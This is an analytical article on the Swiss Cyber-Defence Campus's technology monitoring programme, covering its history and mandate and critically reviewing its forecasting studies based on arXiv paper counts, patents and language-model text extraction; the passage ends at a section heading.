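# Technology monitoring and forecasting at the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus

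## The programme, its people and its customers

The Cyber-Defence Campus (the Campus) is a research unit of the Swiss defence ministry that works on defending computer systems and networks. It belongs to armasuisse, the federal office that buys equipment for the Swiss Armed Forces. One team at the Campus monitors new technologies and tries to forecast which ones will matter for cyber security, up to five years ahead. It uses data on scientific papers, patents and companies, and studies by outside experts. This monitoring and forecasting work (the programme) began as a small research effort and is now part of Swiss national strategy.

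Businesses call the same activity technology intelligence. The Cyber-Defence Campus (2020) described it, in the brochure for a conference on the subject, as monitoring and forecasting technical developments that could help or endanger an organisation. A state that buys military systems has an interest in this because a radio, for example, may stay in service for decades, and its encryption may not stay secure that long.

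### From the attack on RUAG to the Campus

The Campus has its origins in a 2016 cyberattack on RUAG, a defence company owned by the Swiss state. The control committee of the lower house of parliament, GPK-N (2018), obtained details of the data directories involved and rated the incident as serious. The defence ministry (DDPS in English, VBS in German) concluded more broadly in its subsequent action plan, the *Aktionsplan Cyber-Defence*, that its means and procedures were inadequate for the challenges of cyberspace and that it had no strategic-level body able to analyse digital change as a whole and understand it in time.

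Official accounts date this plan to 2016 or 2017 because it came in stages. The minister ordered it in 2016, and the DDPS dates the approval of its steps to October 2016 and an implementation plan to June 2017. The public received a simplified version after a request under the transparency law. Schubiger (2017), in a summary for the yearbook *Année politique suisse*, reported that the plan required 166 posts, about 100 of them new, and that it outlined a platform for closer cooperation, called "CYD-Campus".

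armasuisse Science and Technology, the ministry's technology centre, opened the Campus in January 2019. In its own account the Cyber-Defence Campus (2023) calls the RUAG attack a wake-up call for Switzerland. It has its main site in Thun and two more beside the federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH in Zurich. Its tasks are to identify cyber trends early, to research and develop cyber technologies with universities and industry, and to train specialists. The programme falls under the first of these, along with the scouting of start-ups abroad.

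The Campus is small. The ministry's internal auditors counted 22 staff at the end of March 2021 and put the cost at about CHF 7 million a year (Interne Revision VBS, *Prüfbericht «Cyber-Defence Campus»*, 2021). They judged the Campus favourably on the whole, but found its boundaries with other federal bodies blurred, above all with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's contact point on cyber questions. They also saw a minor risk that its dealings with companies could conflict with procurement contracts, because the Campus is part of armasuisse, a purchasing office. armasuisse accepted the auditors' recommendations but replied that its experts' fields could not and should not be separated exactly from those of other offices.

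### A mandate to know what Switzerland depends on

The programme's present mandate comes from the Swiss Confederation's *National Cyberstrategy (NCS)*, which the Federal Council, the Swiss government, approved in April 2023. Foreign manufacturers now make most key digital technologies. Under Measure M4, which covers trends, risks and dependencies, Switzerland should therefore know which manufacturers it relies on and what risks this brings. Because the technologies change quickly, it should also notice new ones early. Decisions about using them should rest on "autonomous, independent analyses and assessments". The six goals of the ministry's own cyber strategy for 2021–2024 included a similar one, an appropriate degree of technical autonomy.

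Under M4, the Campus works with universities to anticipate technical developments in the cyber field and passes its findings to the bodies concerned. Other institutions have related tasks. For instance, the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences assess the opportunities and risks of new technologies, and a new National Test Institute for Cybersecurity examines products for weaknesses.

Switzerland has made more progress in monitoring technology trends than in analysing its dependencies. The strategy acknowledged that the country was "significantly less advanced" in the systematic analysis of dependencies and product risks, and left companies, universities and authorities to work out jointly how to do it. NCSC's *M4*, the centre's list of current projects under the measure, had five entries in August 2026. The Campus is responsible for two of them, one for monitoring technical developments and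 one for a platform with trend analyses and specialist publications. None of the five descriptions mentions foreign suppliers. Most of the programme's published work is about future technology developments, although a good part of the political case for it is the wish to know Switzerland's dependencies.

### The people

The Campus began monitoring technology before it had a dedicated team. Alain Mermoud chaired the programme of the 2020 conference and by 2022 was head of technology and market monitoring. The Cyber-Defence Campus' *Annual Report 2022* (2023) also lists Dimitri Percia David, whom Mermoud mentored during a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Geneva from August 2020 to July 2022. The title of the fellowship project, "Technology Forecasting and Market Monitoring for Cyber-Defence", fairly describes the programme's work since. Percia David later became a professor at HES-SO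 Valais-Wallis, a university of applied sciences that has remained a partner of the programme, and in December 2024 received an award from the Campus for contributions to technology monitoring.

The separate team dates from 2023. The Campus set it up to strengthen its monitoring under the new national strategy, with Mermoud as its leader, according to *Cyber trend monitoring gains importance at armasuisse* (Thäler, 2024). Valentin Mulder, a former intern, joined full-time in mid-2023. Julian Jang-Jaccard, previously head of the cybersecurity laboratory at Massey University in New Zealand, joined that October. Perceval Faramaz, another former intern, followed in February 2024 to scout for start-ups and watch developments abroad. Interns, fellows and university partners do much of the remaining work. The conference programme for *Leveraging AI for Strategic Technology Monitoring in the Defense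 Sector* (Jang-Jaccard, Bagourd and Anderegg) lists Jang-Jaccard as the team's science lead. The talk is about the team's use of language models to find early signs of innovation in papers and patents.

The Cyber-Defence Campus' *News Archive* records that Vincent Lenders, the founding director, left at the end of July 2025 and that Bernhard Tellenbach took over the division, and with it the strategic management of the Campus, on 1 November 2025. Neither the archive nor armasuisse's *News* (2016), which the office keeps current and which ran to 2 November 2026 at the time of writing, reports a similar change in the monitoring team. Mermoud and Jang-Jaccard therefore probably still held their posts in late 2026, but this rests on the absence of an announcement. Thäler's statement that Mermoud leads the team dates from January 2024.

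### Papers, patents and companies as signals

New technologies usually leave traces before they reach the market. Researchers publish the principle, firms apply for patents on the parts they hope to sell, founders set up companies, and employers advertise for people with the new skills. Each step produces a dated record, and anyone who collects enough of these records can see whether activity around a technology is rising or falling.

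One part of this is bibliometrics, which measures research activity using publications, citations and their metadata, such as dates, authors, institutions and subject labels. If 200 papers on a topic appear in one year and 600 two years later, more people are working on it, or the same people are working harder. A rise in papers tends to be an early signal. Patents are better evidence of commercial hopes, because applicants pay fees and must disclose the invention, but they become visible late, since patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after the first filing. Company records and investments are even closer to the market.

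All of these are proxies for what a defence ministry wants to know. The number of papers on a subject rises when it is fashionable or when a funding agency favours it, whether or not the technology works. Every count also rises as the databases grow. Secret research produces no public papers, which is a problem for a military user.

In the programme, an "emerging technology" is roughly one in which interest is growing fast, and each study has to choose how to measure that interest. The Cyber-Defence Campus' *2024 Annual Report* describes one attempt to measure it automatically, using patents, publications and Wikipedia page visits. The method scores each technology on novelty, growth, impact and coherence, which is roughly whether the work forms a single field. Scoring growth alone would produce a different list from the same data.

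The Campus has also measured research effort more directly, by the working time that universities put into it. *Swiss National Cyberstrategy (NCS)*, by Burkhart, Meier and Tellenbach, counts this time in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a subject count as one. All three were from the Campus but not from its monitoring team, and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences supported them. Twenty-two Swiss universities took part, and the study sorted their cybersecurity research into 14 areas using a taxonomy from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

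| Research areas | Full-time equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest (software and hardware security; cryptology; networks and distributed systems) | 174 | 59% |
| Six in the middle | about 116 | 39% |
| Five smallest | 7.2 | 2% |
| All 14 | 297 | 100% |

Each of the five smallest areas has the equivalent of fewer than one and a half full-time researchers in the whole country, so one professor's retirement could end a subject. The survey was the first of its kind in Switzerland and was meant to help policymakers, universities and industry find gaps and decide where to offer incentives. It cannot show which gaps matter, because a small country may do well to leave some subjects to others, and hours of work do not measure quality. As a measure of input, it complements bibliometrics, which counts research only after it is published.

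### From a question to a user

The programme's central tool is a software platform for technology and market monitoring (TMM), which the Campus develops with partners in government, industry and universities. The current version, TMM 2.0, draws on both free and paid databases. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, supplies the scientific articles. Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups and their investors, and Zefix, the index of Swiss company registers, cover the market. The platform also includes labour market data. Patents were added in 2024, for the first time according to Thäler (2025) in *National Cyberstrategy 2024*. Analysts combine the platform's output with their own research and with what the scouts have learned from start-ups.

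The work on quantum computing is the easiest to follow from beginning to end. The team used several approaches to estimate when a quantum computer will be able to break the encryption that protects the internet, a date security specialists call "Q-Day".

The team collected headlines on quantum topics published between January 2017 and October 2023 from the financial information service Refinitiv Eikon. It found average growth of 250% every two years, which, taken literally, means three and a half times as many headlines each time. Interest jumped with each major milestone, and quantum communication was the most frequent theme. The team also examined projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Users gave most of their attention to learning materials, which the team read as a sign of early adoption.

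Neither source shows what quantum computers can do, so the team tested some. Shor's algorithm is a method for splitting a number into its prime factors on a quantum computer, and common forms of encryption are safe only as long as nobody can do this for very large numbers. The team ran open-source code for the algorithm on machines from IBM, IonQ, Quantinuum and Rigetti through the companies' cloud services. In 2024 these machines could factor numbers such as 15 and 21, and only under significant constraints. The team concluded that factoring the 2,048-bit numbers used in this encryption, which have more than 600 decimal digits, remained a distant goal.

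Coverage in the financial press had been multiplying for years while quantum computers were still factoring numbers small enough to do by hand. An analyst with only the headline counts could easily have expected Q-Day too soon. The experiment is the best argument in the annual reports for pairing counts with technical tests.

The Campus then shared the findings with their readers. Quantum specialists met defence officials at its 2024 conference and at its annual retreat. The Cyber-Defence Campus (2026) reports that quantum technology remained the focus of monitoring in 2025, with twice-yearly reports on the subject and an open-access book in December.

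In 2024 the team also produced two less technical studies with the University of Lausanne. One examined how American companies that rely heavily on AI respond to cyber risk. The other estimated the price of insurance against cyberattacks. These prices are not public, so the researchers derived them from how companies' share prices moved after news of a breach.

### The Observatory and the users

Much of this work is open to the public. In 2022 the Campus helped establish the Swiss Technology Observatory, which presents research on technology monitoring and forecasting on its website. The name reflects the team's vision, stated in the Cyber-Defence Campus' *Technology Monitoring* (2023), of becoming a recognised technology observatory in Switzerland and abroad.

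The team also meets its users at events. In 2024 it held an evening in Lausanne. According to the Cyber-Defence Campus's announcement (2024), partners from industry and universities presented methods and uses of technology monitoring there. The Technology Monitoring Day of 28 August 2025 was aimed more at government. Martin, in *Succes of the Technology Monitoring Day at EPFL*, reports 45 participants from the defence ministry and Innosuisse, the federal innovation agency. They heard the results of three years of research, visited EPFL's laboratories for AI and quantum science, and attended talks on quantum computers and superintelligence. The organisers planned another edition for 2026, but no report of one had appeared on armasuisse's news page by 2 November.

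Thäler lists the programme's main customers as the Swiss Armed Forces, their Cyber Command and the NCSC, which receive early technical assessments and "workable proposals". The Campus as a whole has more customers, including armasuisse's buyers, the Federal Intelligence Service and the federal police.

It is much harder to establish how these customers use the results, because no public document names a procurement or policy decision that rested on the programme's work. The annual report for 2022 comes closest, stating that information from start-up scouting supported the procurement process, but it does not name a purchase. That year the scouts saw 80 technical presentations and referred 30 of them to federal agencies, and the Campus carried out eight proofs of concept.

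Secrecy explains only some of this. The report covers only unclassified activities, but it is more definite about the Campus's security testers, who examined a dozen military systems in 2022, mostly for armasuisse's purchasing units. Procurement projects then implemented the resulting security measures, or the decision-makers formally accepted the remaining risk. The effect of a forecast is harder to trace than a fault found in a system that somebody is about to buy, because a forecast may only change what an official expects, and purchasing files are unlikely to record that.

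## Forecasting technologies from counts of scientific papers

Scientific papers are useful for forecasting because they show trends early. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 comparison of data sources in which trends appeared in scientific articles four to five years earlier than in patents, and nine years earlier than in web searches and news. If the lead over patents holds in general, it covers most of the five years the programme tries to look ahead.

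Two studies by researchers from the Campus and its partner universities tried to use this lead. Both draw on arXiv, a free repository where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Authors assign each paper to one or more subject categories, such as machine learning or robotics, and moderators check the choice. The researchers treated each category as a technology and the number of papers in it as a measure of that technology's development. In *Measuring security development in information technologies*, Percia David, Maréchal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the categories grow along a common curve and how attention to security changes as they grow. Glavackij and colleagues tested whether the same curve can be used for forecasting.

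### The S-curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the market fills up. The logistic function describes this pattern with three parameters:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the level of activity at time t, and L is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Growth is fastest at the inflection point t0, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve takes about 4.4/k units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, where k is its steepness. For papers on computer networking, Percia David and colleagues put t0 in 2008 and k at 0.046 per month, so this rise takes about eight years.

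Long before t0, the 1 in the formula's denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential curve L × exp(k(t − t0)). Over that period, a curve with twice the ceiling and a suitably later inflection point looks practically identical. Early data can therefore show how fast a technology is growing, but they contain almost no information about when the growth will slow or where it will stop.

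### Twenty categories of computer science

Percia David and colleagues downloaded every arXiv paper from August 1991 to December 2020, about 1.86 million in all. They kept the 20 computer science categories that also appeared among the defences listed on Wikipedia's information security page. This left 340,569 papers. Many belong to more than one category, so the 20 category totals add up to 402,093.

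For each month, the study divided the number of papers in a category by the number of all papers uploaded to arXiv, to correct for arXiv's growing popularity. A category's share can therefore level off while its output is still rising, provided the rest of arXiv grows as fast. The study calls a technology "mature" when its share has stopped rising.

They then fitted an S-curve to each series and judged the fit by its reduced chi-squared, which compares the gaps between the curve and the data with the expected noise and is near 1 for a good fit. They accepted 15 of the 20 fits, with values from 1.9 to 5.0, and concluded that most of these technologies follow a common logistic process. They reported that the fitting procedure did not converge for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computational linguistics, and systems and control, which all had values between 10 and 13. Operating systems,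 with only 652 papers, had too little data.

Fifteen acceptable fits are weaker evidence for a common process than they may seem, because Percia David and colleagues tested no other curve. Some of the fitted parameters are also impossible. The table of results gives no unit for the ceilings, but they are probably percentages of all arXiv papers, since networking has a ceiling of 1.1 and made up 0.9% of the downloaded papers. If so, the ceiling for AI is 49,909%, or about 500 times as many AI papers as arXiv has papers of every kind, and the ceiling for machine learning is 12,463%.

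Those two are among the fits that did not converge. But hardware architecture (1,297%) and human–computer interaction (1,767%) are among the 15 good fits, so at most 13 categories have a believable S-curve.

The fitted inflection points, 2071 for AI and 2039 for machine learning, are no more reliable than the ceilings. AI's curve has a steepness of 0.015 per month, so doubling its ceiling and moving its inflection point just under four years later would hardly change the curve over the years with data. The date 2071 therefore depends on where the fitting procedure happened to stop.

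### The fits against later arXiv figures

arXiv has grown a great deal since the study's data ended. It had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, according to *Monthly Submissions* (2026), about 60% more than in the download. Computer science alone added 136,823 articles in 2025, as *Article statistics for 2025* records. The AI category grew faster still. *Authors and titles for 2026* (2026) had 19,667 AI entries by 10 May, half as many as the study counted for the whole period from 1991 to 2020.

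These figures allow a rough test of the fitted curves. Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, which then managed arXiv, told Science (2026) that he expected more than 300,000 papers that year, or about 25,000 a month. arXiv listed 2,905 computer vision papers in *Authors and titles for August 2025* (2025), 3,460 machine learning papers in *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) and 4,580 AI papers in *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026).

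| Category and month | Fitted inflection point | Share of arXiv on the fitted curve | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, August 2025 | 2019 | 13% | 12% or slightly more |
| AI, July 2026 | 2071 | 11–22% | 18% |
| Machine learning, January 2026 | 2039 | 75–125% | 14% |

The ranges come from rounding in the published parameters. The machine learning listing may not cover the full month, but the curve would be far too high even with twice as many papers.

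Computer vision had already passed its fitted inflection point by the end of the data, and its curve was still about right nearly five years later. AI and machine learning had not passed theirs, so their curves were effectively exponential. AI's share happened to keep growing at roughly the old rate. Machine learning's share had been doubling about every two years, which could not go on for long. An analyst in 2021 could not have determined from the two fits which one to trust.

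Percia David and colleagues nevertheless suggested using inflection points to time investments, with buyers of emerging technologies favouring those that have not yet reached their inflection point. Operating systems, with a published inflection point in 2115, would be the most promising choice by this criterion.

The content of the categories is also changing, which no curve fitted to paper counts can capture. Software engineering looked mature, with an inflection point in 2013. But by March 2026, 70% of new arXiv papers in the field concerned large language models, a technology that barely existed when the study's data ended, according to the blog Shape of Code (2026). Morrisett also complained of "AI slop", poor or fraudulent papers written entirely by AI. A rising count may now partly reflect how easy papers have become to write.

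### Attention to security

To measure attention to security, Percia David and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 13 words: secure, security, safe, reliability, dependability, confidential, confidentiality, integrity, availability, defense, defence, defensive and privacy. A category's security attention is the share of its papers that contain at least one of these words. It ranged from 14% in computational complexity to 76% in cryptography and security, with AI at 30% and computer vision at 34%.

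Probably fewer than a third of computer vision papers were about security. Abstracts in that field often mention the availability of training images or the reliability of a classifier, and the word list would count either phrase as a mention of security. It would count an abstract that calls a robot safe for pedestrians, even if the robot is easy to hack. *Making Failure Safe*, a July 2026 paper on collecting data from the open web, would count because of its title alone. The list also misses many security papers, since a quarter of the papers in cryptography and security contain none of its words. Percia David and colleagues did not report checking a sample by hand, so the size of the two errors is unknown.

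Attention to security rose over time in all 20 categories. The authors concluded that developers attend to security late in a technology's life, which agrees with a standard argument in the economics of security that sellers rush products to market and leave security fixes for later. They acknowledged that the rise could instead reflect a general growth of interest in cybersecurity during these decades, and said that correcting for this was hardly feasible.

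The paper's own fitted curves make it less likely that the rise in attention depends on a technology's age. Computational complexity passed its inflection point in 2004 and robotics only in 2022, yet attention rose in both. If age mattered, the trends would probably vary more. The count could also rise because research increasingly relies on data and so mentions its availability more often.

To test whether security attention responds to growth, the authors related monthly changes in security attention to earlier changes in each category's share of arXiv. They found no statistically significant effect in 16 of the 20 categories and a small one in the rest. They describe the two processes as independent, but the result is better read as a failure to find a relation. Monthly changes are poorly suited to detecting a link that may take years to develop, and the authors had to fill gaps in the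 security series by interpolation, for up to 35% of the values in the case of operating systems.

### Authors' opinion of their own field

Percia David and colleagues also tried to measure what researchers think of the technologies they write about. They scored each paper from −1 to 1 using a standard English list of positive and negative words. The monthly averages were all close to zero, from −0.009 for computational complexity to 0.006 for information retrieval.

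They compared these scores with security attention using a method from finance, which runs a separate regression across the categories for each month and then averages the results. Because each regression compares categories within the same month, a general rise in interest in security cannot distort the results. They had expected categories with a more favourable tone to have more security papers, but found that they had fewer. Opinion alone accounted for about 13% of the variation between categories.

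The relation is statistically solid, but vocabulary may explain it. Security papers are about attacks, threats and failures, and a general word list is likely to mark such words as negative whatever the author thinks of the technology. Computational complexity goes against the general pattern, with the most negative score and the least security attention. Its researchers seem unlikely to think worse of their subject than others do of theirs, but they often prove that problems are "hard", a word the list may also mark as negative.

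### Three methods, three years ahead

Glavackij and colleagues used arXiv categories from all fields, including physics, mathematics and finance, and counted the papers in each category per month without converting the counts into shares. After they dropped categories with too short a history, 148 series remained. They cut each series after one-third of its length to represent an emerging technology, and after two-thirds to represent an established one. From each cut, they forecast the next three years and compared the forecast with the actual counts.

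One of the three methods was the S-curve. Another was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past. In the version they used, each month's count depends on the previous month's count and on the error in forecasting it:

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + e(t) + θ·e(t−1)

Here c, φ and θ are constants estimated from the data, and e(t) is the random error in month t. When a series has a trend, as most of these do, forecasters usually apply ARIMA to its changes. Glavackij and colleagues applied it to the counts themselves because other versions failed to converge on the shorter series. Their ARIMA model is therefore a rather weak baseline.

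The third method was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The design came from a model that Amazon researchers built to forecast product demand. A single network learns from many series at once, whereas S-curves and ARIMA need a new fit for each series.

The network was trained on about 13,000 examples, made by sliding a six-year window along each of 148 series, one month at a time. It took the first three years of each window as input and forecast the other three, and its weights were adjusted according to the error. Because some categories are hundreds of times larger than others, each example was divided by one plus the average monthly count in its first three years. A category that grows from 10 papers to 20 then looks much like one that grows from 1,000 to 2,000.

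The main measure of forecast error was the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). It expresses each month's error as a percentage of the true count, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low, and averages these percentages over the forecast period. If the true count is 20, a forecast of 10 has an error of 50% and a forecast of 600 has an error of 2,900%. The error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high.

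The authors kept some categories out of the network's training to test it. On these, the errors were as follows (MAPE in percent):

| Test windows | S-curve | ARIMA | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, mean | 2,955.8 | 55.0 | 41.5 |
| All, median | 36.2 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Emerging, mean | 5,876.4 | 60.2 | 42.6 |
| Emerging, median | 42.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 |
| Established, mean | 35.2 | 49.7 | 39.0 |
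| Established, median | 22.9 | 26.7 | 24.9 |

The S-curve's typical forecast was about as good as those of the other methods, but a few were absurd because of the weakness described earlier. An S-curve must include a period of rapid growth. If a category has been flat so far, the fitting procedure can place that period at the end of the data, where it barely affects the fit, and the forecast then rises steeply. ARIMA made a similar but milder error when it extended accelerating growth that was about to slow.

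Glavackij and colleagues concluded that practitioners should prefer ARIMA to S-curves, and the network to both if they can manage the extra complexity. This seems right for emerging technologies, at least for anyone who wants to avoid very large errors. Their results do not support it for established technologies, where the S-curve had the lowest mean and median MAPE.

The network reduced the average error from 55.0% to 41.5%. The reported improvement of 13.5% is therefore in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about a quarter. The median error fell by only 1.2 points. Most of the advantage comes from avoiding large errors and from the emerging windows.

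The test set was small because the authors set aside only 10% of the categories, about 15, for validation and testing, with two windows each. A single emerging forecast about 900 times too high would be enough to produce the S-curve's mean error of 5,876%. Across all 148 categories, the S-curve's mean error was 985%, a third of the figure for the test categories, so the random draw was unlucky for S-curves.

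A further problem with the comparison, which favours the network, is that the data were split by category and not by date. The network was not trained on the test categories, but it was trained on other categories from the same calendar years it later had to forecast. It received no dates, so it could not look up a particular year, but it could still learn how arXiv categories in general developed during that period. A real forecaster would not have had this information, and neither did the other two methods. Training on everything up to one date and forecasting everything after it would have been a harder test and closer to the programme's actual task.

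### Describing growth and forecasting it

The two studies appeared within weeks of each other and share two authors, Percia David and Mermoud. Percia David and colleagues wrote that their S-curve fits make it possible to forecast future growth. Glavackij and colleagues accepted that S-curves explain past development but doubted that they are much use for prediction.

Their results are compatible. An S-curve is easy to recognise once growth has slowed, and computer vision shows that the fit can then hold for several more years. Before growth slows, the ceiling is guesswork, but that is when a defence ministry would most want to know it. Even the network, the best method for emerging technologies, was typically off by about a third. It also forecast the size of arXiv categories, and the 148 categories treated as technologies included mathematical physics, which is a research field.

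Glavackij and colleagues suspected that broad categories such as machine learning hide patterns in the individual technologies they contain. They suggested repeating the work with OpenAlex, the catalogue that now supplies the programme's platform with scientific articles, because it tags papers from a list of about 65,000 concepts.

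## Finding emerging technologies in patents and full texts

Patent offices sort inventions far more finely than arXiv sorts papers. The Cooperative Patent Classification, which the American and European offices share, has about 242,000 subgroups at its lowest level, and an analyst can treat each one as a technology. Although patents tend to lag behind papers, researchers at the Campus have used them to rank both technologies and companies. More recently, they have turned to the full text of papers and patents, hoping to find technologies that no classification includes yet.

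### Predicting which patents will matter

*Identifying Emerging Technologies and Leading Companies using Network Dynamics of Patent Clusters* (Tsesmelis, Dolamic and colleagues, 2022) starts from 7.1 million US patents granted since 1976. Because a simple count treats trivial and important patents alike, it measures a patent's value by how many patents cite it within five years. Patents in the top quarter get a value of 1, and the rest get 0.

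Recent patents have not had five years to collect citations, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict their value. The classifier uses 13 characteristics, including the number of inventors, the number of claims, the age of the patents cited and the owner's earlier record. The training data contained 15,000 high-value and 15,000 low-value patents. The best classifier, a mix of random forests (models that combine many decision trees), was right for 67% of patents, compared with 50% for guessing.

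The classifier is of limited use in practice because only about a quarter of all patents belong to the top group. If it is equally accurate for both groups, it marks about 41% of patents as valuable, and about 59% of those are not. The errors partly average out in a class with thousands of patents, but not in a class with a few dozen.

### The technology index

To find the classes relevant to cybersecurity, Tsesmelis and colleagues searched all patent abstracts for 59 terms such as "encryption", "firewall" and "bug", and selected the classes to which the matching patents belong. They did not fit S-curves. Instead, they gave each class a score for each of the three most recent years:

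score = (value this year / value last year) × (size this year / size last year) × (size last year)^(1/5)

Here size is the number of patents granted in the class that year, and value is the share of them that the classifier marks as valuable. The technology index is the average of the three yearly scores. The data ended in October 2021, so none of these patents had a complete citation record, and every value in the index is a prediction.

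A class that grows from 100 patents to 150 while its value rises from 0.4 to 0.5 scores 1.25 × 1.5 × 100^(1/5), or about 4.7, for the year. The last factor is meant to penalise small classes, where a handful of patents can produce a large ratio, but it also rewards size. A class with 10,000 patents a year and no growth in patents or value scores 6.3, more than the growing class. The index therefore departs from the paper's definition of emerging technologies as those with the fastest growth in citations and patents.

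Learning methods for neural networks and circuits for addition and subtraction tied for first at 8.02, followed by the personalisation of payment cards at 7.92. Four of the top ten classes concern neural networks or machine learning. The others include wireless protocols, the protection of memory addresses, and hash chains, which underlie blockchains.

Interest in machine learning was certainly rising, but this was already widely known in 2021. Its place in a cybersecurity ranking is also partly due to the method. The formula doesn't account for how much of a class concerns security, so a class with a few encryption patents can rank highly because the rest of the class is growing. The class for addition circuits, which are among the oldest parts of a computer, had only 163 patents. Its score may reflect a jump in a small number, although demand for AI chips could also explain it.

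### Ranking companies

The same system links each company to the classes in which it holds patents. Its impact ranking adds up these links, giving more weight to companies and classes with valuable patents. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon lead, as expected of companies with thousands of patents. AS America, the maker of American Standard bathroom fittings, ranks ninth, probably because of an error in matching company names.

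A second ranking, by normalised impact, corrects for size to bring out smaller firms. CyberArk, Intertrust and Shape Security ranked highest. The printed formula averages products of numbers between 0 and 1, so no score can exceed 1, yet the table gives CyberArk 834. The published ranking must therefore come from a different calculation. It is also sensitive to single predictions. Shape Security has an average patent value of 0.91 because ten of its eleven patents were predicted to be valuable.

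Tsesmelis and colleagues call the rankings highly satisfactory because they match expert expectations, but they describe no procedure for checking this. Even a confirmed match with expert opinion would be weak evidence for a system meant to improve on human intuition. With patents going back to 1976, they could have ranked technologies as of 2010, for example, and compared the rankings with what happened next.

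Mezzetti, Percia David and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed *TechRank*, a ranking for operators of critical infrastructure. Mezzetti, Maréchal and colleagues (2022) developed it for investors in a longer paper, also titled *TechRank*. The method starts by scoring 2,429 cybersecurity companies by how many technologies they work on, and 477 technologies by how many companies work on them. It then recalculates each company's score from the scores of its technologies, and each technology's from the scores of its companies, until the scores settle. One parameter controls whether companies with many technologies count for more or for less. Its best value was 0.92 with 1,990 companies but −1.88 with all 2,429, and the change of sign reverses its effect. The resulting company ranking had almost no correlation (1.4%) with the ranking by Crunchbase, the database that supplied the data. This does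 not show which ranking is better, and Mezzetti, Maréchal and colleagues left a test against later investment returns to future work.

### Technologies that grow together

Technological convergence happens when separate technologies come to share knowledge, methods or people. *Measuring Technological Convergence in Encryption Technologies with Proximity Indices* (Tavazzi, Percia David and colleagues, 2024) measured it among 25 encryption technologies, a field on which the Campus had also published a book of expert studies. The indices were based on the keywords, citations and authors that each pair of technologies shared in OpenAlex, monthly from 2002. Blockchain and public-key cryptography drew closer between 2017 and 2021. This was no surprise, because blockchains use public-key cryptography to sign transactions. The indices also do not correct for the number of papers, so a boom in blockchain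 research alone would raise them. The best method forecast the keyword index a year ahead with a median error of 12%, against 15% for repeating the last value.

### Extracting concepts from papers

Patent classes and OpenAlex concepts can only describe a technology that someone has already named and classified. *LLMs Perform Poorly at Concept Extraction in Cyber-security Research Literature* (Würsch, Kucharavy and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in an attempt to trace the rise of language models through Google Trends and OpenAlex. The data lagged behind events, and the term "transformer", the name of the design behind modern language models, also matched unrelated work.

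They therefore tried to extract the concepts directly from papers. They applied 16 extraction tools, most of them based on language models with 110 million to 350 million parameters, to arXiv papers in eight areas of computer science, two of them close to cybersecurity. They converted the extracted terms into embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to be similar for related words, and plotted them in two dimensions. If the terms captured what the papers were about, the eight areas should have formed separate groups.

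Few clear clusters emerged, and those came from the names and numbering of theorems. Würsch and colleagues blamed the extractors' training data, much of which was news text. Only one extractor was trained on scientific abstracts, and those dated from 1998 to 2002.

Their title slightly overstates what the test can show, because poor embeddings could also have blurred the groups. The researchers found that the choice of embedding changed the results drastically. They could have separated the two causes by scoring the extractors against a list of correct concepts, but they did not.

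As an alternative, they used an ordinary grammar tool to pick out compound nouns, such as "high school". They kept the ones that appeared much more often in arXiv papers than in BookCorpus, a large collection of books. For each half-year from 2017 to September 2021, they recorded which of these nouns were closest to a search term in the text.

Experts on language models compared the results with what they knew had happened. They recognised some real developments, such as the appearance of "large language model" in late 2019 and 2020 and a turn towards research on prompts. But "fine-tuning" returned no results, and "conversational agent" returned no informative ones. ChatGPT, a conversational agent, appeared just over a year after the data ended, so the method missed the development that a forecaster in 2021 would most have wanted to foresee. The successful matches are also weaker evidence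 than they seem, because people who know the outcome can easily find hints of it in noisy tables.

### From sentences to triples

The next attempt kept more of each sentence by using semantic triples, which reduce a statement to a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a sentence about how transformers work becomes "transformer, rely, attention mechanisms". *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025), by Sternfeld, Kucharavy, Percia David, Mermoud, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, presents a pipeline that extracts such triples in bulk and uses them to look for technological convergence.

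The pipeline first converts each document to plain text, removes citations and writes out abbreviations, so that "LLM" and "large language model" become the same term. A language model then extracts triples from the text.

To choose the model, the researchers marked 547 triples by hand in 100 passages from a survey article on language models and kept a fifth of the passages for testing. They compared spaCy, a conventional grammar-based tool, with three open models of 7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a prompt with a few examples and was used either as released or after fine-tuning (further training on the marked passages). The last column below gives the share of triples whose subject or object did not appear in the passage, allowing for small differences in spelling.

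| Method | Triples per passage | Output in the right format | Triples not matching the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 8.1 | 100% | 2.6% |
| spaCy | 3.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, examples only | 15.3 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 13.4 | 30% | 21.3% |
| Starling, examples only | 13.0 | 100% | 4.6% |
| Starling, fine-tuned | 10.8 | 100% | 24.8% |
| Mistral, examples only | 5.3 | 60% | 16% |
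| Mistral, fine-tuned | 17.0 | 75% | 41.1% |

Fine-tuning made invented content more common in all three models. Sternfeld and colleagues suspect that the models had already been tuned so much that further tuning damaged them. The training set was also very small, at about 80 passages from a single article.

They chose Llama with examples only, which was clearly the best of the three by these measures. But a triple passes if its subject and object occur in the text, even if the relation between them is wrong. The comparison also omits how many of the human annotators' triples each model found, although a hand-marked set is normally used to measure this.

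### Filtering and noun stapling

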